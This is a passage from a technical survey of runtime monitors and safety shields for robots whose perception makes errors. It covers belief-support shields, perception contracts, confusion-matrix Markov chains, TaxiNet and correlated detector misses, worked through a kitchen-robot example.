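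Ferrando and Malvone's monitor has six possible verdicts. Besides true, false and "?", it can report that the property will stay undecided whatever happens next, that the monitor will never observe a violation, or that it will never observe the property being satisfied. Ferrando and Malvone prove that a true or false verdict always agrees with the verdict of a monitor with full visibility. The proof assumes that every visible fact is correct. If the camera reports a spatula with full confidence and the object is a knife, the monitor receives a false fact rather than an unknown one, so this result does not apply.

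A monitor can lose information if it treats each use of an unknown input as a separate unknown. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) avoids this by storing the input as a variable and calculating with it algebraically. In the paper's example, the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that tracks only ranges adds the missing reading to its running total and later subtracts it as if it were a different number. It gets a sum between 12 and 20, so it cannot determine whether the limit was exceeded. The symbolic monitor cancels the unknown and gets exactly 16, which is a certain violation.

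Kallwies and colleagues show that this method's verdicts are always correct and as precise as the available information permits. If one press of the pause button is uncertain, the monitor stores the arm's status as an unknown that each later press flips. A single reliable reading of the arm's status light then determines the unknown and every state since the uncertain press. Purely Boolean and purely linear monitors of this kind need only a fixed amount of memory, but combining the two can make the memory grow with the length of the run.

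The method also accepts error bars. If a sensor reads 7 and has a tolerance of 1, the monitor stores "between 6 and 8". Suppose the kitchen robot's arm reaches 1 metre, and a range finder with a tolerance of 10 centimetres puts a person at 1.05 metres. The person may be within reach, so the shield should treat *near* as true. Here too the uncertainty has to be declared, and the guarantee is absolute as long as the declared tolerance is right. If a reading is off by 30 centimetres, the monitor can reach a wrong conclusion even though its reasoning is valid.

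### Tracking every state that the reports allow

A shield can account for a detector's mistakes without the detector flagging them, provided the designer knows which mistakes are possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield on this idea, modeling the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Each action moves the world at random to a new hidden state s, and the robot then receives an observation z with probability O(z | s). Wrong labels fit this model if the state contains the true situation and the true state of the rule's automaton, and the observation is the reported label. A missed detection is then one of the observations that can occur while a person is near.

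The shield keeps a belief support, the set B of states that the observations so far do not rule out. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write out the update. After action a and observation z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 },

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′. A state stays in the set if the world could have reached it and the detector could have produced this report there. The sizes of the probabilities play no part, only whether they are zero.

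Here, a support is winning if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid every state in which the automaton is in "violated". The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning. The ordinary shield is built the same way, but with single states instead of sets of states.

Suppose the kitchen robot handles knives, spatulas and cups, and its detector's only mistake is sometimes reporting a knife as a spatula. When the gripper closes, the shield applies the following logic.

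| Reported object | What the gripper may hold | Handover area |
|---|---|---|
| knife | knife | blocked |
| spatula | spatula or knife | blocked |
| cup | cup | allowed |

This shield blocks the misread knife that got past the ordinary one, but it also stops the robot from passing anyone a spatula. Even if the detector reports a spatula a hundred times in a row, the knife stays in the support, because a knife could have produced every one of those reports. A later report of a knife, however, removes the spatula from the support at once.

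Theorem 2 of Carr and colleagues covers rules that only forbid states, as both kitchen rules do. Any policy that follows this shield reaches a forbidden state with probability zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an action will remain available, so the shield may block everything and leave the robot stuck. Carr and colleagues therefore prefer specifications that also name states to reach, which rule out dead ends. The shield can't force the robot to reach those states, but a policy that keeps trying every allowed action will get there eventually.

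Theorems 4 and 5 concern errors in the model. Under Theorem 4, a shield built from a partial model is valid for the real system if both have exactly the same possible transitions, even if the probabilities differ. For rules that only forbid behavior, Theorem 5 allows the partial model to include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. The sentence introducing Theorem 5 in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct. According to the paper, a shield with such hard guarantees is generally impossible if the model is relaxed further.

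These theorems let the partial model differ from the real system in its transition probabilities and rewards, but not in its observations, so the list of mistakes the detector can make has to be right. Suppose the designers never saw a knife reported as a spatula and entered a zero for it. The second row of the table then reads "spatula", the shield allows the handover area, and the robot takes the knife there. The support no longer contains the true state, and the shield cannot detect this. Listing too many mistakes is safe for a rule that only forbids, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 5, because every real run is still a run of the model and the shield is safe on all of those. However, it enlarges the support and reduces the number of allowed actions.

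The robot can sometimes detect a wrong list. If it receives a report that the model rules out in every state of the support, the new support is empty, so something in the model must be false and the robot can brake. But a knife reported as a spatula produces no such contradiction, since spatulas are common.

Knowing the support is not enough to make a policy safe. In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, agents that received the support as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices. The support summarizes what has happened, but the shield also checks where each action could lead.

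Computation also limits the method. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and in the worst case the time to find the winning ones grows exponentially. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the model into smaller parts and compute a shield for each, with successor states at the borders so that the parts fit together. They report that this produces safe agents in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle.

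#### When the reports rule nothing out

The support shrinks only when some report is impossible in some state. Suppose instead that every report can occur in every state, so that O(z | s) > 0 for all z and s. The condition on observations is then always true, and the update becomes

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }.

The formula no longer contains the report z, so the support is the set of all states that the robot's actions could have led to. The robot would compute the same set without any perception. The shield allows only actions that are safe in all of those states.

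Under the simple abstraction, this means the kitchen arm never moves. Under Rule 2, the robot must treat every object it grips as a knife until the encoders show an open gripper. The robot keeps both rules, but its camera no longer helps the shield.

This case is normal for learned detectors. Given enough images, an image classifier will probably make almost every possible mistake at least once. Tests on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, have produced this collapse. A designer can make the shield work again by treating the rarest mistakes as impossible. The guarantee is then no longer absolute, because it fails whenever one of those mistakes happens, and it should be stated with a probability.

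### Contracts on perception

Each of these guarantees depends on a condition limiting how far the reports may depart from the truth. Verification researchers call such a condition a perception contract. A contract C is a set of pairs, each containing a true trace and a reported trace permitted for it. The theorem is then that the true trace satisfies the rule on every run whose true and reported traces form a pair in C. "No missed triggers and no false releases" is a contract, and so is the list of mistakes used to compute a belief support.

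A contract can also limit how many errors occur in a row. Suppose a person always spends at least two steps in the approach zone before coming within reach, and the detector never misses a person in the zone or within reach on two consecutive steps. The shield lets the arm move fast only after two consecutive reports that nobody is there. If someone enters the zone at step 1 and the detector misses them, it must report them at step 2. The arm brakes to slow by step 3, when the person may come within reach, and is stationary at step 4, as Rule 1 requires. After any report of a person, the shield keeps the arm braking or stopped until it again has two empty reports in a row, which cannot both be misses. With this contract, the arm regains its speed despite detector errors, and the guarantee is as strict as before on every run that satisfies the contract.

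The same contract does not guarantee Rule 2, because a single missed *pick* can lead to a violation. A contract for the knife could instead require the detector to recognize it at least once in the first five steps of each carry. That is sufficient if the shield remembers the recognition until the gripper opens and every route from a knife to the handover area takes more than five steps.

#### Finding the weakest sufficient condition

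A designer who guesses a contract for the detector may require more than the rule needs. The designer can instead compute the weakest assumption, which permits every detector behaviour that keeps the system safe. This computation needs only a model of the rest of the system, which helps when the detector is a neural network with millions of parameters.

Each position in the model combines the true situation, the true automaton state and the shield's recorded state. At each step the detector may give any report, the policy may take any action the shield allows, and the environment may respond in any way the abstraction permits. The algorithm first marks as lost every position where the true trace has broken the rule, then works backwards. It marks a report as unacceptable at a position if some allowed action and response could then lead to a lost position. It marks a position as lost once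 every report there is unacceptable. When nothing more changes, the acceptable reports at each position form the weakest assumption. This is the safety game again, with the detector as the player trying to avoid a breach.

For Rule 1 under the simple abstraction, the result is the condition in the one-sided lemma. The detector must report every person within reach, and it may also report any number of people who are not there. For Rule 2, the result is weaker than the lemma's condition. The detector may miss a pick-up if it reports one later, before the robot can reach the handover area, and it may report a false *put* while the robot is carrying nothing. The lemma's condition rules out both errors, although neither leads to a breach.

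The weakest assumption depends on the model. If someone moves the counter closer to the knife rack, a late report that used to be acceptable may no longer be. The assumption also refers to true positions, so it is a good standard for testing a detector on images where those positions are known. The robot can't check it while running because it has no true positions to compare with.

#### What a runtime check can detect

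To check a contract while the robot runs, the designer has to translate it into something the robot can observe. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe the relevant concept, diagnosability. A fault is diagnosable if an observer who cannot see it directly can always eventually infer it from later observations. In one of Bollig's examples, an invisible error always leads to a visible change in the system's output two steps later, so the observer can then be certain that the error happened. In another, the output after an error is identical to the output without one, so no observer can tell the two runs apart.

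Some breaches of a perception contract are diagnosable. If the detector reports a person beside the robot at step 20, nobody anywhere at steps 21 and 22, and the same person in the same place at step 23, then it has missed them twice in a row. A check can flag this at step 23. By then the arm may have moved next to the person at step 22 or 23, so the check can't prevent that safety breach, though it can stop the robot before another. Bollig notes that a fault can be diagnosable even when there is no bound on how long the diagnosis takes. A check prevents a safety breach only if it finds the error before the robot can act on it.

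A second sensor makes more errors diagnosable. If a pressure mat registers weight beside the robot while the camera shows nobody, one of them is wrong, and the shield can stop the arm without identifying which. If a person steps over the mat and the camera misses them, the sensors agree and the error goes undetected.

Checks on the detector's reports can't catch the worst errors in the kitchen. If the detector misses a person for their whole visit, its reports are the same as for an empty kitchen, and if a knife looks like a spatula from every angle, its reports are the same as for a spatula. In both cases the contract is broken and the theorem no longer applies, but every check passes. So a check that has never raised an alarm is weak evidence that the contract holds. Better evidence has to come from outside the robot, through tests in which someone knows the true labels. These tests measure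 how often the detector errs but don't prove that it never does.

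## How are misclassification rates combined with the automaton?

Testing a detector on labelled images gives an error rate, for example that it misses 2 per cent of the people within reach. To calculate the probability that the robot breaks its rule from this rate, a designer has to model how the robot reacts to a wrong report, how many reports it receives, what its automaton records about past reports, and whether misses occur singly or in runs.

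*Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) drops the assumption of perfect sensing and calculates the probability that a controller satisfies its temporal-logic specifications, taking the sensor's error probabilities as given. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gets the error probabilities from a confusion matrix, which most detector developers already compute.

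### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

In this version, the confusion matrix C has a column for each true class and a row for each reported class. The entry C(y, x) is the share of test examples of true class x that the detector reports as y, so each column adds up to 1.

Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing at all is on the pavement, and whatever is there stays there. The car has three requirements. If there is a pedestrian, it must stop at cell 56. If there is none, it must not stop at cell 56. It must never stop earlier. For illustration, Badithela and colleagues chose this matrix:

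| Reported | True: pedestrian | True: object | True: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car receives a new report at every step and treats it as true. If the report is "pedestrian", the car follows a braking strategy that software synthesized from the requirements. If the report is "object", the car slows to speed 1 and keeps going. If the report is "nothing", the car accelerates towards its maximum speed. Its speed can change by at most one unit per step.

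The method has four steps:

1. Fix the true class x, for example "pedestrian".
2. For each state s of the car and each possible report y, look up the state K(s, y) to which the controller takes the car.
3. Add C(y, x) to the probability of moving from s to K(s, y). If several reports lead to the same state, their probabilities add up:

   P(s → s′) = sum of C(y, x) over all reports y with K(s, y) = s′.

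4. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next. Pass it, together with the formula, to a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely the chain is to satisfy the formula. Badithela and colleagues used one called Storm.

They prove that the probability on this chain equals the probability for the car itself, given that classification errors are the only source of randomness.

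One of the paper's cases can be worked by hand. A car that starts at cell 1 with speed 10 can stop at cell 56 only if it brakes at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. That takes ten reports. Each of the first nine can be either "pedestrian" or "object", since both slow the car down, and the probability of getting one or the other is 12/15. The tenth must be "pedestrian", because after "object" the car rolls on at speed 1. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15. The paper gives this as 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.

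Slower cars do much better. If the maximum speed is 1, the outcome depends on the one report the car receives just before cell 56. When the pavement holds an object, the car correctly drives on with probability 13/15, about 87 per cent. The probability of stopping for a pedestrian generally fell as the maximum speed rose and, for a given maximum, as the starting speed rose. A fast car covers more ground between reports and has fewer chances to correct an error.

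#### Why recall alone is the wrong target

Developers of safety-critical detectors usually try to maximize recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports. This usually lowers precision, the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are right. Badithela and colleagues repeated the calculation for a series of precision and recall pairs, with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which breaks the second requirement. In their parametrization, a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 reports a pedestrian 30 per cent of the time when the pavement is empty. A detector that always reports a pedestrian has perfect recall, but it makes the car break the second requirement every time.

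The label "pedestrian" triggers the rule about stopping and releases the rule about not stopping. The kitchen robot's two rules don't conflict in this way, so for Rule 1 (the arm is still whenever a person is within reach) the only downside of higher recall on *near* is lost working time.

### Matrices that match the rule

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object separately and treats them all as equally important. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) changes both. If a car stops for one pedestrian just as it does for five, the detector doesn't need to find all five. The paper's proposition-labelled matrix therefore has a row and column for each combination of propositions, such as "there is a pedestrian and there is an obstacle", and counts camera frames instead of objects. Because detectors do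 worse on distant objects, the paper also computes a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, and the Markov chain uses the one for the car's current distance from the object.

The test used YOLOv3, an object detector that other researchers had trained on a different set of images, on 85 driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20 per cent. Counted by frame, it reported a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 frames that contained pedestrians but no obstacles, or 27 per cent. It did not report both a pedestrian and an obstacle in any of the 20 frames that contained both.

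The detector was so weak that the estimated probability of the car meeting its requirements was only about 20 per cent, even at a maximum speed of 1. At low speeds, using distance bands doubled the estimate, and proposition labels raised it further. The coarser matrix had made the estimate too pessimistic. The car was no safer, since the detector and controller did not change. The paper also tested 50 random matrices at each of several pedestrian detection rates, and the probability came close to 1 only when the detection rate was above 99 per cent.

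For the kitchen robot, the relevant matrix is the one for *near*, which means "at least one person is within reach". If two cooks stand by the arm and the detector finds only one, *near* is still correct and the arm still stops, but a test that scores the detector cook by cook would count a miss.

### Working backwards from a target

The same calculation can be reversed to find the detection rate that achieves an acceptable probability of failure. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this with assume-guarantee contracts, which pair assumptions about a component's inputs with guarantees about its outputs. Given contracts for the whole system and a known part, an operation called the quotient computes a contract for the missing part.

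In their example, the system is again a car approaching a crosswalk. The controller is known and the detector is missing. The system contract requires the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk and lies between 1 and 10. To get the controller's contract, Incer and colleagues computed the success probability with a model checker for several detection rates and fitted a straight line below the results. In the resulting contract, if the detection rate for pedestrians, TP, is at least 0.6, then the success probability is at least 1.58 TP − 0.622.

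The required detection rate follows by setting one below the other:

1.58 TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 − 0.099d, so TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

At d = 1 the detector must find about 96 per cent of pedestrians, and at d = 5 about 70 per cent. From about d = 6.7 the formula gives a required rate below 60 per cent, and the controller's own assumption applies instead. A detector team can test against these numbers without a model of the car.

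Their target falls to zero at d = 10. With a constant target of 99 per cent, the required detection rate would be 102 per cent, so no detector could meet it with this controller contract. The designers would have to change the controller or find a tighter bound. The straight line is also based on sampled detection rates, and Incer and colleagues state that it applies only to the range they sampled.

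### TaxiNet: a vision system in a closed loop

The car example uses invented error rates and a stationary pedestrian. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The controller uses both estimates to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

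Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five classes and the angle into three. They then replaced the camera and the network with two confusion matrices, computed from 11,108 images with known positions. The network's size therefore has no effect on the analysis. For the angle, the matrix has these counts:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
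| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities for the chain. For example, an aircraft pointing straight ahead appears to point left with probability 2,139 / 7,035, about 30 per cent. Overall, the network put 62 per cent of the images in the right distance class and 70 per cent in the right heading class.

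The paper gives its error probabilities only as graphs, but it includes the model's code, which is simple enough to follow by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, so it should not turn. But if the network reports that it is on the line and pointing left, the controller turns right. The probability of a right turn, including rarer combinations of reports that also cause one, is 0.27. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The next pair of reports makes the controller turn right again with probability 0.037, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. The probability of a breach by this route within two decisions is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. This figure may not be accurate for a real aircraft because the model is coarse, with a single turn moving the aircraft from one of three heading classes to the next.

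This route depends on the 211 images in which an aircraft pointing right appeared to point left. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network makes no blatant errors such as confusing the two sides of the centre line, but their position matrix contains eight images in which it confused left and right, and the 211 heading errors are of the same kind. Because of the zero in the table, the model also gives no probability to an aircraft pointing left appearing to point right, although the only evidence is that this didn't happen in 2,101 images. Confidence intervals on the matrix can allow for small samples, but the paper's intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data.

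#### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard that rejects images producing patterns of activity in the network's inner layers that are associated with large errors. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed. On these images, accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent for distance and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading, and the probability of a breach fell. The paper reports that the probability of aborting is very small.

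That last result depends on the model's assumption that rejections of successive images are independent. Each image has a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6 per cent. But successive images show almost the same stretch of taxiway in the same light. If the guard rejects one because of glare, it will probably reject the next as well, and the system will abort more often than the model predicts.

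The whole analysis also depends on an assumption, stated in the paper, that the test images are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will meet and that this distribution does not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) computes separate TaxiNet confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. In bright conditions, the network classified a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead correctly 964 times and as centred but pointing to one side 44 times. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621.

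A single matrix for all conditions hides this difference and can cause large errors. Suppose a detector misses 4 per cent of people in the dark and nobody in bright light, and works half the time in each. The pooled miss rate is 2 per cent, so the calculated probability of missing a person in five frames in a row is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. The true probability is half of 0.04⁵, or 51 in a billion, which is 16 times higher.

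### Adding the rule's memory

The car and aircraft controllers react only to the latest report. A shield also reacts to earlier reports, through its automaton state, so a Markov chain whose states describe only the physical situation can't give the right probabilities for what happens next.

The solution is to take the product of the physical model with two copies of the automaton, one that reads the true labels and one that reads the reports. Each state of the larger chain is a triple (x, q, g) of the physical situation, the automaton state on the true trace and the shield's recorded position, the same combination as in the search for the weakest assumption. In each step:

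- The true label f(x) moves q to its next state.
- The detector gives a report r with probability C(r, f(x)).
- The policy chooses an action a from allowed(g, r), the actions that the shield permits after that report.
- The shield moves to δ(g, r, a), and the world moves to a new situation x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a).

The probability of a transition is the sum, over all reports and actions that lead to it, of the product of these probabilities. The robot has broken the rule when q reaches "violated", whatever the value of g. Since f(x) is a set of propositions, C must be a proposition-labelled matrix. The product chain is larger than the physical model, but according to Badithela and colleagues, model checkers have handled chains with billions of states.

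For Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife), the two automaton states can combine in four ways before a breach:

| True state | State in the shield | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| not carrying | not carrying | no restriction, and none needed |
| carrying | carrying | the shield blocks the handover area |
| carrying | not carrying | the shield allows the handover area, so a breach is possible |
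| not carrying | carrying | the shield blocks the handover area unnecessarily |

A missed *pick* or a false *put* moves the chain to the third row, and a false *pick* or a missed *put* moves it to the fourth. The chain leaves the third row when the robot puts the knife down or breaks the rule.

#### Rule 2 over fifty pick-ups

Suppose that the detector labels a knife as something else in 2 per cent of pick-ups, that errors on different pick-ups are independent, and that there are no false *put* reports. If the robot picks up a knife 50 times, the probability that all 50 labels are right is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, so the probability that at least one is wrong is about 64 per cent.

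Not every misread knife ends up in the handover area. Assume that the policy would take it there in one carry out of ten if the shield did not intervene. Then a pick-up leads to a breach with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the probability of at least one breach in 50 pick-ups is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent.

The factor of one in ten describes the policy, whereas the original safety theorem held for any policy. To keep the guarantee independent of the policy, a designer has to assume the worst one, which here heads for the handover area on every carry. The shield stops the robot only if the detector recognized the knife, so the robot breaks the rule every time the detector missed it, and the probability of a breach is the full 64 per cent. A model checker can find such worst cases if the designer leaves the choice of action open instead of assigning it probabilities.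 The choice between the two figures matters in practice because a policy trained behind a shield may never have had a reason to learn to avoid the handover area.

The probability of a breach grows with the number of pick-ups, from 9.5 per cent to 63 per cent after 500, and tends to 1 over an unlimited run. A probabilistic guarantee for a rule that begins with "always" therefore needs a time limit.

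The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable breach probability to a permitted misclassification rate, as with Pacti. To keep the probability of a breach over 50 pick-ups at or below 1 per cent, the probability per pick-up can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/50), about 0.0002. With the same policy, the detector can then misread at most 0.2 per cent of knives, a tenth of the assumed rate.

False *put* reports add to the risk even at a much lower error rate, because the detector can make this mistake at every step of the carry. If a carry lasts 20 steps and the detector falsely reports *put* with probability 0.1 per cent at each step, the shield loses track of the knife in 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent, of carries. That is about as often as it misses the pick-up, although the error rate per report is 20 times lower. Errors late in the carry leave the robot less time to reach the handover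 area.

### Misses that come in runs

All these calculations treat the error in each report as independent of the previous one. But a camera that sees the same person from the same angle in two successive frames will often make the same mistake twice.

Suppose a person stands within reach of the kitchen arm for 50 frames. The detector reports once per frame and misses the person in 2 per cent of frames on average. Assume the policy moves the arm whenever the shield allows it, any correct report stops the arm, and the arm needs five steps to reach the person. A single missed frame then breaks Rule 1, but the person is harmed only if the detector misses five frames in a row.

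If the misses are independent, five given frames are all misses with probability 0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. A run of at least five misses can begin at frame 1, or at any of frames 2 to 46 if the frame before was not a miss. Adding up these cases gives

0.02⁵ × (1 + 45 × 0.98) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1.4 in 10 million. (Strictly, the sum is the expected number of such runs, but two in one visit are so unlikely that it makes no difference.)

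Now assume that a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.9. To keep the average at 2 per cent, runs of misses must begin as often as they end. If b is the probability that a miss follows a correct report, then 0.98 × b = 0.02 × 0.1, so b is about 0.00204. A run of at least five begins at frame 1 with probability 0.02 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0131. It begins at any later frame with probability 0.98 × b × 0.9⁴ = 0.00131, and there are 45 such frames. The sum is

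0.0131 + 45 × 0.00131 = 0.072.

Some visits contain two such runs, so the probability of at least one is slightly lower, about 7 per cent. That is roughly half a million times the probability for independent misses.

The confusion matrix gives 2 per cent misses whether the misses are independent or persistent, and in both cases a visit contains one missed frame on average. With independent misses, a visit typically contains a single missed frame. With persistent ones, most visits contain none and a few contain a run that lasts ten frames on average. The matrix is the same because it doesn't depend on the order of the test images. To estimate the 0.9 probability that a miss follows a miss, someone has to label consecutive frames of video and count how often this happens. The designer then adds whether the detector missed the last frame to the state of the product chain, and the rest of the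 method works as before.

Persistent errors are more dangerous than independent ones if damage requires a run of misses, but less dangerous if a single miss is enough. The probability that the detector misses at least one of the 50 frames is 64 per cent for independent misses but 11 per cent for persistent ones, since 1 − 0.98 × (1 − b)⁴⁹ = 0.11. Persistence also helps the car that starts at speed 10. It stops for the pedestrian with probability 9 per cent if each of its ten reports is drawn independently. If it received the same report throughout, it would stop whenever that report was "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15, or 67 per cent.

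For Rule 2, errors can persist from one pick-up to the next. Suppose that 2 per cent of kitchens have a knife that the detector always misreads, and that the detector makes no errors in the other kitchens. In an affected kitchen, the probability of at least one breach in 50 pick-ups is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Across all kitchens, the probability of a breach is then about 2 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent, but almost all of the breaches occur in the same few kitchens.

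Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, criticize the usual detector evaluations for scoring each frame separately. They cite the 2018 accident in Tempe, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. Their logic for perception can express requirements on sequences of frames, such as that a new object gets a class within a second and keeps it until it disappears. A weaker version is that the class must be correct in at least four out of five frames.

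In the kitchen example, the four-out-of-five requirement rules out the harmful run of five misses, and it can be tested on labelled video. Checking that the class is stable doesn't require true labels but, like the runtime checks on a perception contract, it can't catch an error that never changes.

### A filter that is quick to raise the alarm and slow to clear it

Designers can't easily change how a detector's errors cluster, but they can filter its reports before they reach the shield. A simple filter reports *near* as soon as the detector reports a person, and keeps reporting it until ten frames pass without a detection. Since *near* is a trigger for Rule 1, the extra reports can't cause a breach. The filter also removes the one-frame flicker that switched off the shield with the approach-zone model.

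After a detection, the filter covers the next nine misses. The person now comes to harm in the middle of a visit only if the detector misses 14 frames in a row, the nine that the filter covers and five more. With persistent misses, such a run can begin at any of frames 2 to 37, each with probability 0.002 × 0.9¹³ = 0.00051, which adds up to 1.8 per cent. But the filter can't help if the detector misses the person from the moment they arrive, because there is no earlier detection to extend. The probability of that case is still 1.3 per cent, so the total is about 3 per cent.

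| Probability per visit | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 broken, no filter | 64% | 11% |
| Rule 1 broken, ten-frame filter | 2% | 5% |
| Harm, no filter | 1.4 in 10 million | 7% |
| Harm, ten-frame filter | 3 in a billion | 3% |

When misses are independent, the filter removes nearly every breach except those in which the detector misses the person in the first frame. It helps much less when misses persist. Extending the memory from 10 to 31 frames then lowers the probability of harm only to about 1.4 per cent, because people whom the detector misses on arrival account for 1.3 per cent, which a longer memory doesn't reduce. Reducing that part requires detecting people before they come within reach. Suppose the shield also stops the arm for anyone detected in the approach zone within the last ten frames, and that people spend at least nine frames there. A person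 then comes to harm on arrival only if the detector misses their last nine frames in the zone and their first five within reach, which has probability 0.02 × 0.9¹³, or about 0.5 per cent.

For Rule 2, the earlier knife contract plays the same role as this filter. It requires the detector to recognise the knife in at least one of the first five frames of a carry. If the detector misreads a knife in 2 per cent of frames, the contract fails in 3 carries out of a billion when errors are independent, but in 1.3 per cent of carries when they persist as above. With persistent errors, the probability of a breach over 50 pick-ups falls only from 9.5 to 6.4 per cent.

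The ten-frame filter reduces working time because the arm waits nine frames longer than necessary after each visit and false alarms last longer. If the detector reports a person in 1 per cent of empty frames, independently, the filter keeps the arm stopped for 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, of the time when nobody is there. With a memory of 31 frames, this would rise to 27 per cent.

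## How often are labels wrong on real robots, and do the errors cluster?

The kitchen calculations assumed a detector that misses a person in 2 per cent of frames. Published tests report miss rates from about 3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, but they count misses differently. For example, some count each person in each image, while others count each object over a whole run. The rates also depend on the confidence threshold and on where the test images came from. Few of the tests took place beside a moving arm, so they show which conditions cause errors better than they predict a particular robot's error rate.

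### People

Robots on solar-construction sites work among people who kneel and bend under the panels. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested the effect of posture by rendering 200 simulated scenes several times, changing only the human figures. Their detector found 87.5 per cent of the people in 50 real photographs, but they also used those photographs to choose its threshold. In the simulated scenes, it found 54.6 per cent of 968 upright workers. When the same figures took poses copied from site images, such as kneeling and bending, its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower.

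A crouching person also fills fewer pixels, but this explains only part of the gap. Among 130 well-separated people, the gap was 29 points. It shrank to 18 points when Agarwal and colleagues reduced the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 25 when they enlarged the posed ones instead. A second detector, OWLv2, did about 15 points worse on the posed figures across all 968 people, though its result on the 130 was compatible with no difference. The absolute rates are less informative, because replacing one set of upright figures with another also changed recall by 17 points.

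Hidden body parts have a similar effect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors for street scenes, found that hiding any one body joint significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case is a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle that leaves only the head and upper body visible, as a kitchen counter would.

Camera angle can matter even more. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a standard person detector on street videos filmed from above. With each annotated pedestrian counted once per frame, the detector found 43 per cent in one scene and 26 per cent in another. On six frames from a camera pointing almost straight down, it found 9 per cent. A designer who moves the kitchen robot's camera to the ceiling can't assume the old error rate still holds.

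Lidar measures distance with laser light, so it doesn't depend on room lighting, but the software that interprets its data still makes mistakes. In tests for orchard robots described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a network that used only lidar distances missed 77 of 719 people (11 per cent) and raised 101 false alarms. A network that also used the strength of the reflections raised only 11 false alarms but missed 126 of 724 people (17 per cent). The false alarms included a tree trunk and a rubbish bin. Each network detected some people the other missed. Since *near* triggers Rule 1 (the arm is still whenever a person is within reach), a shield could treat it as true if either network reports someone. It would then miss only the people both networks miss.

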